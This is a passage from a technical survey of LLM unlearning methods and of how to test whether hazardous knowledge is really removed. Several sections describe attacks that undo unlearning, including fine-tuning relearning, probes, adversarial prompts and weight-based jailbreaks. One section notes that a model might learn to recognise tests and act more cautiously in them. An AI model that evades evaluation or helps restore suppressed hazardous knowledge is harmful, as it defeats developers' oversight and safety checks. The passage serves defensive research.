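The edit also seems shallow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which changes just three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), RMU moves the vectors mostly along the directions in which they already vary most, and further training can easily reverse such changes.

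Results also vary a lot between models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, scored models from 0 to 1 on a combination of forgetting and general knowledge. RMU raised Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40 but barely changed the scores of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 models of similar size. They then changed RMU's losses to compare only the directions of the vectors, and adjusted *α* during training because the best value differed widely between models. This version did better on three of the models but scored zero on Llama.

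But Zhu and colleagues searched over RMU's settings and got it to work very well on a slightly older Llama model. A poor result for an unlearning method may therefore mean only that nobody found the right settings. Shkabrii and colleagues tried a total of about 2,400 settings when they compared seven methods across eight tests.

The paper's own method, PINT, performed best on average. It keeps a retain loss like RMU's but sets a weaker condition for the forget set, which is that the last-layer vectors should contain no information about the next token. PINT measures this with a statistic that is zero only when the vectors and the next token are independent. The vectors can still differ from one another, so the model can still give varied and fluent answers. PINT kept the accuracy on university subjects at 97%. On Llama-3-70B, it lowered the cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6% and MMLU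 by only 0.2 percentage points.

### The Gauss-Newton step

In all these methods, the forget loss and the retain loss conflict, and the retain loss is computed on only a small batch of text at each step. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, February 2026) introduces K-FADE, which computes the direction of each step so as to protect retained behaviour.

It asks which small change to the weights, *δ*, raises the loss on the forget set the most for a given change in the model's outputs on the retain set. For a small *δ*, the gain is

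gain ≈ *g*ᵀ*δ*

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on the forget set. This multiplies each weight's change by its gradient and adds up the results.

The cost is the average KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions on the retain set. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are the same. Since it can't go below zero, it is at its minimum when *δ* = 0, so its slope there is zero. The first term that matters is therefore the quadratic one:

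cost ≈ ½ *δ*ᵀ*Gδ*

The Gauss-Newton matrix *G* describes the curvature, meaning how sharply the retained predictions respond to changes in each weight or pair of weights.

The task is now to maximise the gain for a fixed cost. At the best *δ*, every weight must offer the same extra gain per unit of extra cost, because otherwise the developer could do better by moving one weight less and another more. The extra gain from moving the weights is *g* and the extra cost is *Gδ*, so *g* = *μGδ* for some number *μ*. Solving for *δ* gives

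*δ* = (1/*μ*) *G*⁻¹*g*

The fixed cost determines *μ*. The best direction is therefore the gradient divided by the curvature, and this is the Gauss-Newton step.

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1 and no interaction between them, and the forget gradient is (1, 1). A plain gradient step moves both weights equally, while the Gauss-Newton step moves the first weight 1/100 as far as the second.

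| Step | Change in the weights | Cost to retained behaviour | Gain in forget loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | (0.1, 0.1) | ½(100 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.1²) = 0.505 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20 |
| Gauss-Newton | (0.01, 1) | ½(100 × 0.01² + 1 × 1²) = 0.505 | 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 |

For the same increase in loss on the retained text, the Gauss-Newton step gains five times as much as the plain step. Almost all of the increase from the plain step comes from changing the first weight, which the retained text depends on heavily, but that change provides only half of the step's gain. The Gauss-Newton step's advantage comes entirely from the difference in curvature between the two weights. If both had a curvature of 100, the two steps would be identical, so the method helps little where hazardous and harmless knowledge depend on the same weights to the same degree.

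This is harder to calculate for a real model, because with seven billion weights *G* would have 49 billion billion entries. McKinney and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and rebuilds each layer's part of *G* from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. An earlier method used a cruder approximation that kept only the curvature of each weight on its own, and it did much more damage in their comparison.

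Another problem is that the formula would move weights with almost no curvature very far, because such moves appear harmless. K-FADE therefore adds a small constant, known as damping, to the curvature, which makes the calculation stable and discourages large moves.

K-FADE is still a form of gradient ascent, and the loss it raises also has no upper bound. It limits the ascent by taking only a few steps, each scaled to change the retained predictions by about the same amount.

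### How K-FADE compares

McKinney and colleagues took four steps each against WMDP's biology and cybersecurity forget sets, changing only part of four layers in Zephyr-7B. They calculated the curvature on 4,000 Wikitext passages and, for cybersecurity, added 4,000 harmless passages on that subject. The table compares K-FADE with RMU and ELM, which trains the model to respond to hazardous topics with harmless, coherent text. The last column shows how much each method changed the model's predictions on 30,000 everyday instructions.

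| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Fluency (out of 10) | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

K-FADE lowered WMDP scores about as much as the older methods did, with differences well within the margin of error. Its advantage is that it changed the model's other behavior less, shifting predictions on everyday instructions little more than half as much as RMU did. Even so, the model produced gibberish when asked an ordinary question about how a virus enters a cell.

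K-FADE did even better on TOFU, where the forget set contains exactly what the model was fine-tuned on. With 10% of the authors to forget, a single step reached a forget quality of 0.85, compared with 0.02 for a simplified version of negative preference optimization. Gradient difference also failed, and it cut the model's general score to 0.07, compared with 0.57 for K-FADE and 0.61 for a model trained without those authors.

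### Adding the edit back after more training

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models for 200 steps on Wikitext, non-hazardous biology papers or a small part of the forget set. Wikitext alone restored the RMU and ELM models' original biology scores on WMDP. K-FADE resisted Wikitext better than the others did, but fine-tuning on biology text undid its unlearning. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, had earlier reported a similar result, in which fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on models trained on filtered data.

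K-FADE's more useful property is that the edit can be stored and used again. The developer subtracts the original weights from the unlearned ones, keeps the difference, and adds it to the model after any later training:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This lowered the biology scores again, even for models that had trained on part of the forget set. It recovered only some of the lost effect, but K-FADE's stored edit worked considerably better than RMU's or ELM's. Stored edits probably still work because 200 steps of fine-tuning don't move the weights very far, so a change that suppressed the knowledge before still points in roughly the right direction. A much longer update could make them less useful.

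This helps a developer who keeps the weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on a customer's data, which happen to include the Velm town guide. After training, the company can add the stored edit that suppresses knowledge of Velm and test the result before letting the customer use the model. The customer never handles the weights, so they can't skip the edit. Li and colleagues likewise argue that a company can always apply unlearning just before it puts a model into service. Running a full unlearning procedure each time would be a burden for a model updated as often as Cursor's Composer, but adding a stored edit takes only one addition per weight.

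Adding the edit again after fine-tuning does not protect released weights, because whoever downloads the model decides whether to do it, and someone who wants the hazardous knowledge back will not. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE is not an effective defence in that case. A released model needs an edit that survives further training without being added again. Some methods aim for this, including the one that Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) add to RMU and other edits in *Not All Change Is Damage*.

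### Building a forget set

A good unlearning method can still fail if the forget set is poor. WMDP's biology forget set is made up of the papers that Li and colleagues used to write the test questions, and its cybersecurity set is made up of the GitHub passages most relevant to the test. Unlearning never uses the questions themselves, but this overlap probably makes the test easier than removing hazardous knowledge in practice. A developer facing a new kind of hazard would need experts to assemble a forget set first.

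Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had a language model rather than experts write the forget set. Given only the name of a field, such as "biosecurity", GPT-4o-mini listed ten subfields. For each subfield, it wrote 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from primary school to PhD, or 800 in total. It then turned each bullet point into five short textbook chapters. Zhu and colleagues split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

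They compared this synthetic textbook with the experts' set and two cheaper alternatives. GPT-4o-mini produced one by listing key facts about the field and the other by picking out relevant documents from two large collections of training text. The table shows the models' scores on WMDP's biology questions after RMU with each forget set.

| Forget set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
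| None (original model) | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Experts' papers | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| Synthetic textbook | 30.9% | 49.2% |
| Selected training text | 31.7% | 56.7% |
| List of key facts | 45.7% | 71.2% |

With Mistral, the synthetic textbook worked as well as the experts' papers. With Llama, it removed slightly less than half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the list of key facts removed none of it. Each score is an average over the three settings that best balanced forgetting and general ability. RMU could perhaps have lowered Llama's score using the list of key facts, but apparently only by doing at least as much harm to the model's general ability.

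The ranking was different for cybersecurity, where the list of key facts gave Mistral its lowest score, 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the experts' set. This makes it hard to tell in advance whether a cheap forget set will be good enough.

Unlearning with a badly chosen set of texts can also remove unrelated abilities. Zhu and colleagues tested a cybersecurity collection that other researchers had gathered from relevant websites and filtered by length or keywords. Applying RMU with this collection cut Mistral's score on school mathematics problems from 50.2% to 4.5%.

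Variety seems to matter more than using the original text. When Zhu and colleagues tried to make models forget the Harry Potter novels, a synthetic textbook about the novels worked better than excerpts. Skipping the steps that generate subfields, reader levels and bullet points made the text more repetitive and the unlearning worse.

A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests may leave the most dangerous details out of a synthetic textbook on weapons, so the forget set would have the least coverage of the knowledge that most needs removing. A model without such training could supply those details, but the developer would then have to guard the forget set as closely as the knowledge it is meant to remove.

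Unlearning affects somewhat more than the exact texts in the forget set, as RMU's results on WMDP's private biology questions showed. But those questions came from the same experts and field. If a forget set for Velm contains only the town guide and several paraphrases of it, the weights could still hold what the model learned from the ferry timetable.

Updates can also make a complete forget set incomplete. If a model learns about a technique published after the developer built the set, neither the set nor a stored K-FADE edit will cover it. The developer has to collect new texts and calculate another edit on top of the earlier ones.

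## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

An edited model can answer every question about the Velm clock wrongly while the eleven minutes remain in its weights. To check whether the fact is still there, a tester can ask multiple-choice questions, ask open-ended questions, approach the fact indirectly, examine the model's internal activity, or retrain the model and see what returns. Retraining takes the most resources and is the hardest test to pass for a model that only suppresses a fact.

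### Multiple-choice and open answers

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are easy to run and produce a single number, but that number depends on how the tester reads the answer. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrained models that had undergone unlearning and scored them on WMDP's biology questions in two ways. The usual method takes the most probable letter, while the other ignores the letters and takes the answer whose text has the highest average log-probability per token. The models had roughly regained their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, especially after negative preference optimization, so two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weights.

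A score that stays high after unlearning is ambiguous too. *SHRED* (2026) searched the matching forget set for long words from each correct WMDP answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model could lose everything it learned from the cybersecurity forget set and still answer many of the questions from what it learned elsewhere.

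Open-ended questions are closer to what people ask a chatbot, but the answers are harder to score. Many tests count the words that an answer shares with the correct one, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes cases where such scores indicate successful unlearning although the model has only rephrased the answer. For example, a model meant to forget that a clock "runs eleven minutes fast" could answer "at noon it shows 12:11", which states the same fact in different words.

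Most tests also check only the model's most probable answer, but chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so asking again can produce a different reply. *Leak@k* (2025) examines many answers to the same question. If each answer has a 2% chance of revealing the eleven minutes, the chance that at least one of 64 reveals it is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to TOFU's invented authors. Negative preference optimization lowered the score for single answers from 26.7% to 18.6%, but the score over 64 answers was still 75.9%, down from 84.3%. A model can also guess some facts in 64 attempts, so these scores need comparing with those of a model that never learned about the invented authors.

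Asking a question in a different form is sometimes enough to show that a model still has the knowledge. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse 159 geography questions, and both refused all of them. A smaller model then suggested possible answers, and Proud and Fram asked the copies whether each suggestion was right. When the suggestions included the true answer, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unaltered model. The copies plainly still had the knowledge, though an attacker would have gained little, since the smaller model's most common suggestion was just as accurate over the full set. RMU gave a similar result. In eight runs that edited a late layer, accuracy at ranking possible completions fell to between 47% and 60%, but yes-or-no questions still picked out the true answer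 every time.

Adversarial prompting has also recovered knowledge from unlearned models that seemed to lack it under ordinary questioning.

### Questions that need several steps

A model that no longer states a fact may still be able to infer it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give an example from the Harry Potter novels. After unlearning, a model may no longer state that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but if it retains the fact that both are children of Arthur Weasley, it could infer this in one step.

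For each of two models, the team chose 100 facts from the novels, each supported by other facts, and mapped the chains of reasoning that led to them. They then removed only the chosen facts and scored each chain. A chain scored 1 if the model now got any link wrong. Otherwise, its score was the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the weakest link. Across five unlearning methods, average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.11 to 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B. Much of the support for the removed facts had survived, particularly in Gemma.

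With one version of negative preference optimization, removing the supporting facts as well raised Gemma's score from 0.39 to almost 1, but the share of neighbouring questions that the model answered as before fell from 93% to 20%. Removing only the smallest set of facts that would break every known chain gave a score of 0.58 and kept that share at 84%.

These scores show that the premises survive unlearning, but not that the model combines them when someone asks. The team picked the facts with the most supporting chains, so an average fact is probably harder to reconstruct. Hazardous knowledge may resemble the chosen facts more than an average fact, though, because a laboratory protocol follows partly from general biology that the developer wants to keep.

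In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the models multi-step questions. In a chain question, they might ask which continent a person's country of citizenship is on, without naming the country. An elimination question rules out the alternatives, and a backward question requires reasoning from a false consequence to a false premise. The table shows the drop in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy as a share of its original level. The task vector method subtracts the weight changes from fine-tuning on the forget set.

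| Method | Direct questions | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative preference optimization | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

A tester who used only direct and chain questions would rate the first two methods far too highly. But indirect questions don't always reveal more knowledge, as RMU's result on elimination shows. A large fall in the elimination score could mean the edit damaged the model's reasoning, and a small fall could mean the questions were easy to guess. Multi-step tests therefore need a comparison set of equally complicated questions about facts that nobody tried to remove.

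### Reading the internal activity

A probe is a small program trained to read information from a model's activation vectors. Li and colleagues tested RMU with probes that only had to choose among four answers, and these recovered little information. Reisizadeh and colleagues later used probes that write out an answer, training them on 80% of the forget set and testing them on the rest.

One of their questions asked for the year of an event in a news story, and the correct answer was 2005. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probes on a layer near the end produced 2005 for all three. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU had a lower multiple-choice score than two versions of negative preference optimization, yet the probes recovered more from it.

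Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain how a model can hold a fact that never affects its output. In its last step, a model turns the final activation vector *h* into a score for every possible token:

*s* = *Wh* + *b*

The probability of token *i* is then exp(*sᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*sⱼ*) over all tokens. Suppose moving *h* in a direction *v* adds the same amount to every score. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so no probability changes. If unlearning made the last step respond in this way to the direction that encodes the clock's error, no output would show the error, but a probe could still read "eleven".

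A probe also learns from its own training, so it needs a control. The same probe should fail when trained on a model that never learned the facts. A probe reads only the activity that a particular question produces, and the weights may hold more, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

### The held-out-facts test

The simplest retraining test is to fine-tune the model on the forget set and then ask it about the same facts. *BLADE* (2026) reports such a test. However, if a model correctly answers "eleven" after being fine-tuned on the Velm town guide, the retraining may have restored old knowledge or taught the fact again.

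Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on some of the facts.
4. Ask about the others.

Suppose a developer removes 100 unrelated facts about Velm from a model, then retrains it on 80 of them, including the mayor's birthday and the colour of the lighthouse. The other 20 include the fact that the clock is eleven minutes fast, which can't be inferred from the 80. If the model can then say how fast the clock is, the information must still have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was hiding it.

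The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the original weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the clock been nine minutes fast instead of eleven, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

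Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU, WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap, and random birthdays of invented people. For each collection, they retrained the model on four groups of 157 questions and tested it on a fifth. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They tried several retraining settings and kept the best result, since a determined attacker would do the same.

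Their measure, the recovery rate, is

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model is retrained the same way because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers). The settings for these methods were reasonable, since each one reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

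Guessing inflates this measure. Suppose a model answers 65% of the held-out questions correctly before unlearning, 28% after it and 57.2% after retraining, and that retraining leaves the original model at 65%. The recovery rate is 57.2/65, or 88%. But a model that guessed blindly would score 25%, which counts as a recovery rate of 38%. With guessing subtracted, the rate is (57.2 − 25)/(65 − 25), or about 80%. The conclusion is the same either way, but comparisons between methods should use the same calculation throughout.

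Two controls support the design. In the first, a model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after training on the others, so learning some birthdays helped very little in guessing the rest. In the second, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge was certain to still be in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%.

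The one encouraging result also came from the birthdays, when the model had learned them in ordinary fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is not far above guessing if the original model knew nearly all of them. The rate after RMU stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first fine-tune a model on invented people, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for virology learned in pretraining. For the same reason, knowledge from a recent update might be easier to remove than older knowledge.

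A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a low one doesn't prove that it is gone. An unlearning method could hide each fact in a different way, so that recovering 80 of them would not help recover the other 20. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't be used for skills such as programming.

### What later retraining tests found

Later work mostly confirms the result. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the removed facts and tested them on the rest. In the worst case, accuracy rose from 0% to more than 60%. The two sets had no facts in common, but this doesn't rule out inferring facts in one from the other. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* refines the held-out-facts test by comparing methods at the same accuracy before retraining. Otherwise, a method that removed little can seem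 robust because it leaves little to recover.

The training settings can also make a retraining test uninformative. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied these settings and found that one optimizer recovered nothing from any model while another ruined them all, and neither result is evidence about robustness. A tester should first show that the chosen settings can recover knowledge from a model in which it is known to be hidden, as Deeb and Roger did with their half-frozen model.

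Feng and colleagues found the opposite problem in a multiple-choice version of TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on some of the questions, and its score on the others improved considerably. The model had no earlier knowledge of the invented authors to recall, so the questions must contain patterns that help with guessing. On such a benchmark, retraining would seem to restore knowledge the model never had.

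### Recoveries that are not genuine

Even when a score does rise, the model may not have regained usable knowledge. A 2026 study of knowledge recovery examined six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, which scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning. Altering the models' internal activity raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, and the score of a version made with a variant of RMU from 34.3% to 57.9%. When the models answered in full, only 40% of the RMU version's newly correct answers and 47% of the variant's came with reasoning that supported them. In the rest, the model contradicted itself, wrote incoherently, or chose the right option without an explanation that led to it.

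Part of this incoherence came from the unlearning. On questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the answers looked genuine. The samples were small, so these percentages are imprecise, but they show that multiple-choice scores can overstate how much the recovered knowledge would help someone.

Another of the six versions rose from 26.4% to 54.1% after training on school mathematics, while its MMLU score rose from 24.9% to 54.7%. Mathematics problems can't teach virology, so the biology must have been in the weights. But the model had been too damaged to answer anything before this training, so its low score couldn't show whether the unlearning had affected the targeted knowledge in particular. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) warns that a collapsed model may also recover so little that it looks resistant to relearning.

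### Why test results expire

These tests apply only to the weights they were run on. Even a harmless update can undo suppression, as training on Wikipedia text did in McKinney and colleagues' experiments, so results from before an update may not hold afterward.

An update can also add hazardous knowledge that the model didn't have before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning from its users, some of whom are security researchers discussing vulnerabilities for good reasons. Over six months it becomes better at exploiting software, although nobody intended this and it passed its tests at release.

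If conversations from continuous testing enter the model's training data, the model may learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. The developer would have to keep those conversations out of the training data and replace the test questions from time to time.

Tools for testing a model can stop working when the model is updated. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studied safety classifiers that read a model's embeddings, the numerical summaries it makes of a text. The classifiers failed abruptly once the embeddings had shifted by about 1% to 2%, and the paper recommends retraining such classifiers after every update. The same caution applies to probes, because one that detects no hazardous knowledge in an updated model may only be out of date.

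### Drift limits and retesting

The Oxford initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the tested version, with an automatic retest if it moves too far. It also proposes continuous certification by regulators and logs of what the model learned from each update, but says none of these ideas is fully developed.

It is difficult to choose a suitable measure of distance. The total change in the weights is easy to calculate, but a short round of fine-tuning can undo an edit while barely changing the weights. A limit on the total change strict enough to prevent this might also prevent the model from learning anything useful.

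Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer a more precise limit. They look for a region *T* around the current weights in which

average of *φ*(*θ*′, *x*, *y*) ≤ *δ* for every *θ*′ in *T*

Here *φ* measures how badly a model with weights *θ*′ does on an example, and *δ* is the worst average the developer will accept. In the simplest case the region is a box, with upper and lower limits for each weight. After any update, the developer moves the weights to the nearest point inside the region, so the property still holds whatever the update data contained. After several updates, the weights must stay where all the earlier regions overlap.

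This would spare the developer a full retest, but only for the property that *φ* measures. If *φ* is the score on a multiple-choice test, the guarantee would also hold for a model that merely suppresses the answers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues demonstrated the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages, where the properties are much simpler than the absence of weapons knowledge. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also train them outside the region.

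*RADE* (2026) measures drift in behaviour instead. It proposes testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and calculating

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of response that version *t* gives to request *x*, such as answering or declining. If 20 of 1,000 requests get a different type of response after an update, *D* is 2%, and a person can inspect those 20. This is cheap enough for every release, and it would catch a model that has stopped refusing. It would miss a model that used to say the Velm clock was nine minutes fast and now says eleven, because both versions answered. *RADE* recommends scoring the content separately for this reason.

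Frequent retesting is fairly practical because the test takes little computing compared with most updates. Deeb and Roger's published settings call for 12 short training runs, each going through 628 questions six times, or about 45,000 questions in total, counting repeats. Writing independent questions on a hazardous subject and finding people qualified to judge the answers would probably cost more than the computing.

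Outsiders such as regulators may also want evidence of removal. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) consider a provider that keeps both the original and the edited model and compares the log-probability each gives to the removed text. If the probability of "eleven" fell from 0.95 to 0.001, the gap between the log-probabilities would be 6.9, while for retained text it should be near zero. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested combined a clear gap with good forgetting, good retention and protection against outsiders detecting what had been removed. A large gap shows that the provider changed something, but suppression produces one as easily as erasure does. Tiwary and colleagues also describe a way to train a model to widen the gap, so a regulator should not accept a large gap as proof of removal.

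### What a sound test after an update would include

The tester should start with the exact file that people will use. Developers often train in a 32-bit number format and release the weights in a 16-bit one called bf16, where rounding can erase a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. When Proud and Fram saved some lightly edited models in bf16, the edits' effect on the log-probability of the target text was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller than in the training copies. Rounding can also hide recovery. After their gentlest retraining of a model that had lost its ability to program in Perl, 82% of the regained ability vanished in 16-bit form, though nearly all of it remained after stronger retraining. The retraining test should therefore also be scored in full precision.

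Testers would then give each updated model a fixed set of questions, to show what has changed since the last version, and a new set that nobody could have tuned the model to pass. Both sets should include multi-step questions and open-ended questions that the model answers many times, and people should read some of the answers. Testers also need results from the original model and, if possible, from one that never learned the material, such as a small model trained on filtered data. A general knowledge test would show whether a low score comes from removing the hazardous knowledge or from damaging the model more broadly.

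The held-out-facts test should be routine whenever the developer claims erasure, plans to release the weights, or has a model that will keep learning. The tester would run it on a separate copy and delete that copy afterwards, since retraining may have restored the hazardous knowledge. For a model updated every few hours, the developer could run the questions on each version and the retraining test on a fixed schedule, with an extra run after any update that touched a related subject. The developer should also decide in advance which results would block a release, and keep the last version that passed in case it needs to revert.

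## Damage to neighbouring knowledge and abilities

Unlearning usually removes some legitimate knowledge too. A model edited to forget weapons biology may also get worse at ordinary virology, and a general knowledge test can easily miss this. Suppressing knowledge during pretraining has the same problem. DETER targeted medicine but also made models worse at biology.

### Why removal spills over

Research on a virus and research on a vaccine against it describe the same proteins in much the same words, so a model relies on many of the same weights to predict both. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou measured this overlap in Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of text, they ranked the model's weights by how sensitive its predictions were to them. Hazardous texts shared 12 percentage points more of their top 100,000 weights with harmless texts from the same fields than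 with Wikipedia. The difference was only about one point among the top 10,000 weights, so the measure is crude.

The overlap does harm because an unlearning step changes the loss on other texts too. A step of gradient ascent adds *ηg*ꜰ to the weights, where *g*ꜰ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and *η* is the step size. For another text with gradient *g*,

change in loss ≈ *η* (*g*ꜰ · *g*)

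The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 1) for hazardous text, (1, 0.5) for a virology textbook and (1, −1) for Wikipedia. The step raises the loss by 2*η* on the hazardous text and by 1.5*η* on the textbook, but doesn't change it on Wikipedia. A developer whose retain set is Wikipedia would see no harm. Adding virology to the retain set would reveal the damage, but the forget loss and the retain loss would then pull the same weights in opposite directions.

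Some dangerous abilities don't rely on any facts unique to them that a developer could remove. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which combine many pieces of knowledge and are spread more widely through the weights. One of their examples is a model that rebuilds a security exploit from basic programming concepts. To stop a model from working out the Velm clock's error from the ferry timetable, a developer would have to remove the timetable too, and the model could no longer tell users when the ferry leaves.

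### How a broad test hides the damage

Suppose 1% of the questions in a test are about the adjacent topic. If accuracy on them falls from 80% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, the total score falls by only 0.55 percentage points (0.01 × 55). A share of about 1% is realistic, since 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are about virology.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) introduced WMDP++, an extended version of the WMDP test, to expose damage to neighbouring knowledge. GPT-5.2 sorted WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 categories per field, then wrote four harmless questions for each category in the same technical style, giving 100 "boundary" questions per field. The biology questions cover subjects such as viral structure, viral evolution and the principles of diagnosis, but leave out laboratory protocols.

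They then applied five unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B: RMU, ELM, negative preference optimization (NPO), SimNPO and OrthoGrad. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the edited model with the original. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forget step that would affect a small retain set. The table shows the biology results for Zephyr. The last column is the highest WMDP score that any of three jailbreaking methods achieved.

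| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | School and college biology | Boundary questions | WMDP biology under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% | not tested |
| RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% | 36.4% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% | 54.1% |
| Negative preference optimization | 25.3% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% | 51.7% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% | 41.4% |
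| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 52.7% | 57.7% | 36% | 47.4% |

RMU lowered scores by one point on MMLU and by three on school and college biology, but by 51 points on the boundary questions. Llama's boundary score in biology fell from 100% to between 26% and 48%, depending on the method. In cybersecurity, the two models' boundary scores fell from 96% and 97% to between 25% and 77%.

SimNPO did the least damage to Zephyr's boundary score, but it also removed the least. It is fairer to subtract the 25% expected from guessing and compare the share of each kind of knowledge that remains. After RMU, Zephyr kept 16% of its advantage over guessing on the hazardous questions and 30% on the harmless ones, a 14-point gap that none of the ten edited biology models exceeded. By this measure, the methods barely distinguished weapons biology from neighbouring biology.

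A human expert checked the cybersecurity boundary questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The questions are supposed to require specialist knowledge, yet the original Llama, which scored 69% on WMDP's biology questions, got every one of them right. They may be easy, or clues such as length may reveal the correct answer, which in WMDP is often the longest. If clues help, part of the drop could reflect a weaker ability to spot them. Diamant and colleagues also chose settings by their effect on WMDP and MMLU, or used models that other teams had released, so they didn't select for preserving adjacent knowledge. Better settings might do less harm. Chance can't explain the 51-point drop, because with 100 questions it would shift a score by only about five points.

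### What the attacks added

WMDP scores were a poor guide to how well the edited models would resist attack. In biology, RMU lowered Llama's score to 25.0% and OrthoGrad lowered it to 27.4%. The strongest attack, which uses the model's weights to search for text to put before a question, raised the RMU model's score to 28.1% and the OrthoGrad model's to 62.5%. Two attacks that use only conversation had no effect on the OrthoGrad model, so its knowledge was fairly safe from people without the weights.

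Diamant and colleagues credit RMU with the most robust removal, but general damage to the model probably explains much of its success on Llama. The biology edit cut the model's MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%. The cybersecurity edit cut it to 23.0%, which is below chance, and a model that damaged is of little use to an attacker. RMU's result on Zephyr is more convincing because that model kept nearly all its general knowledge.

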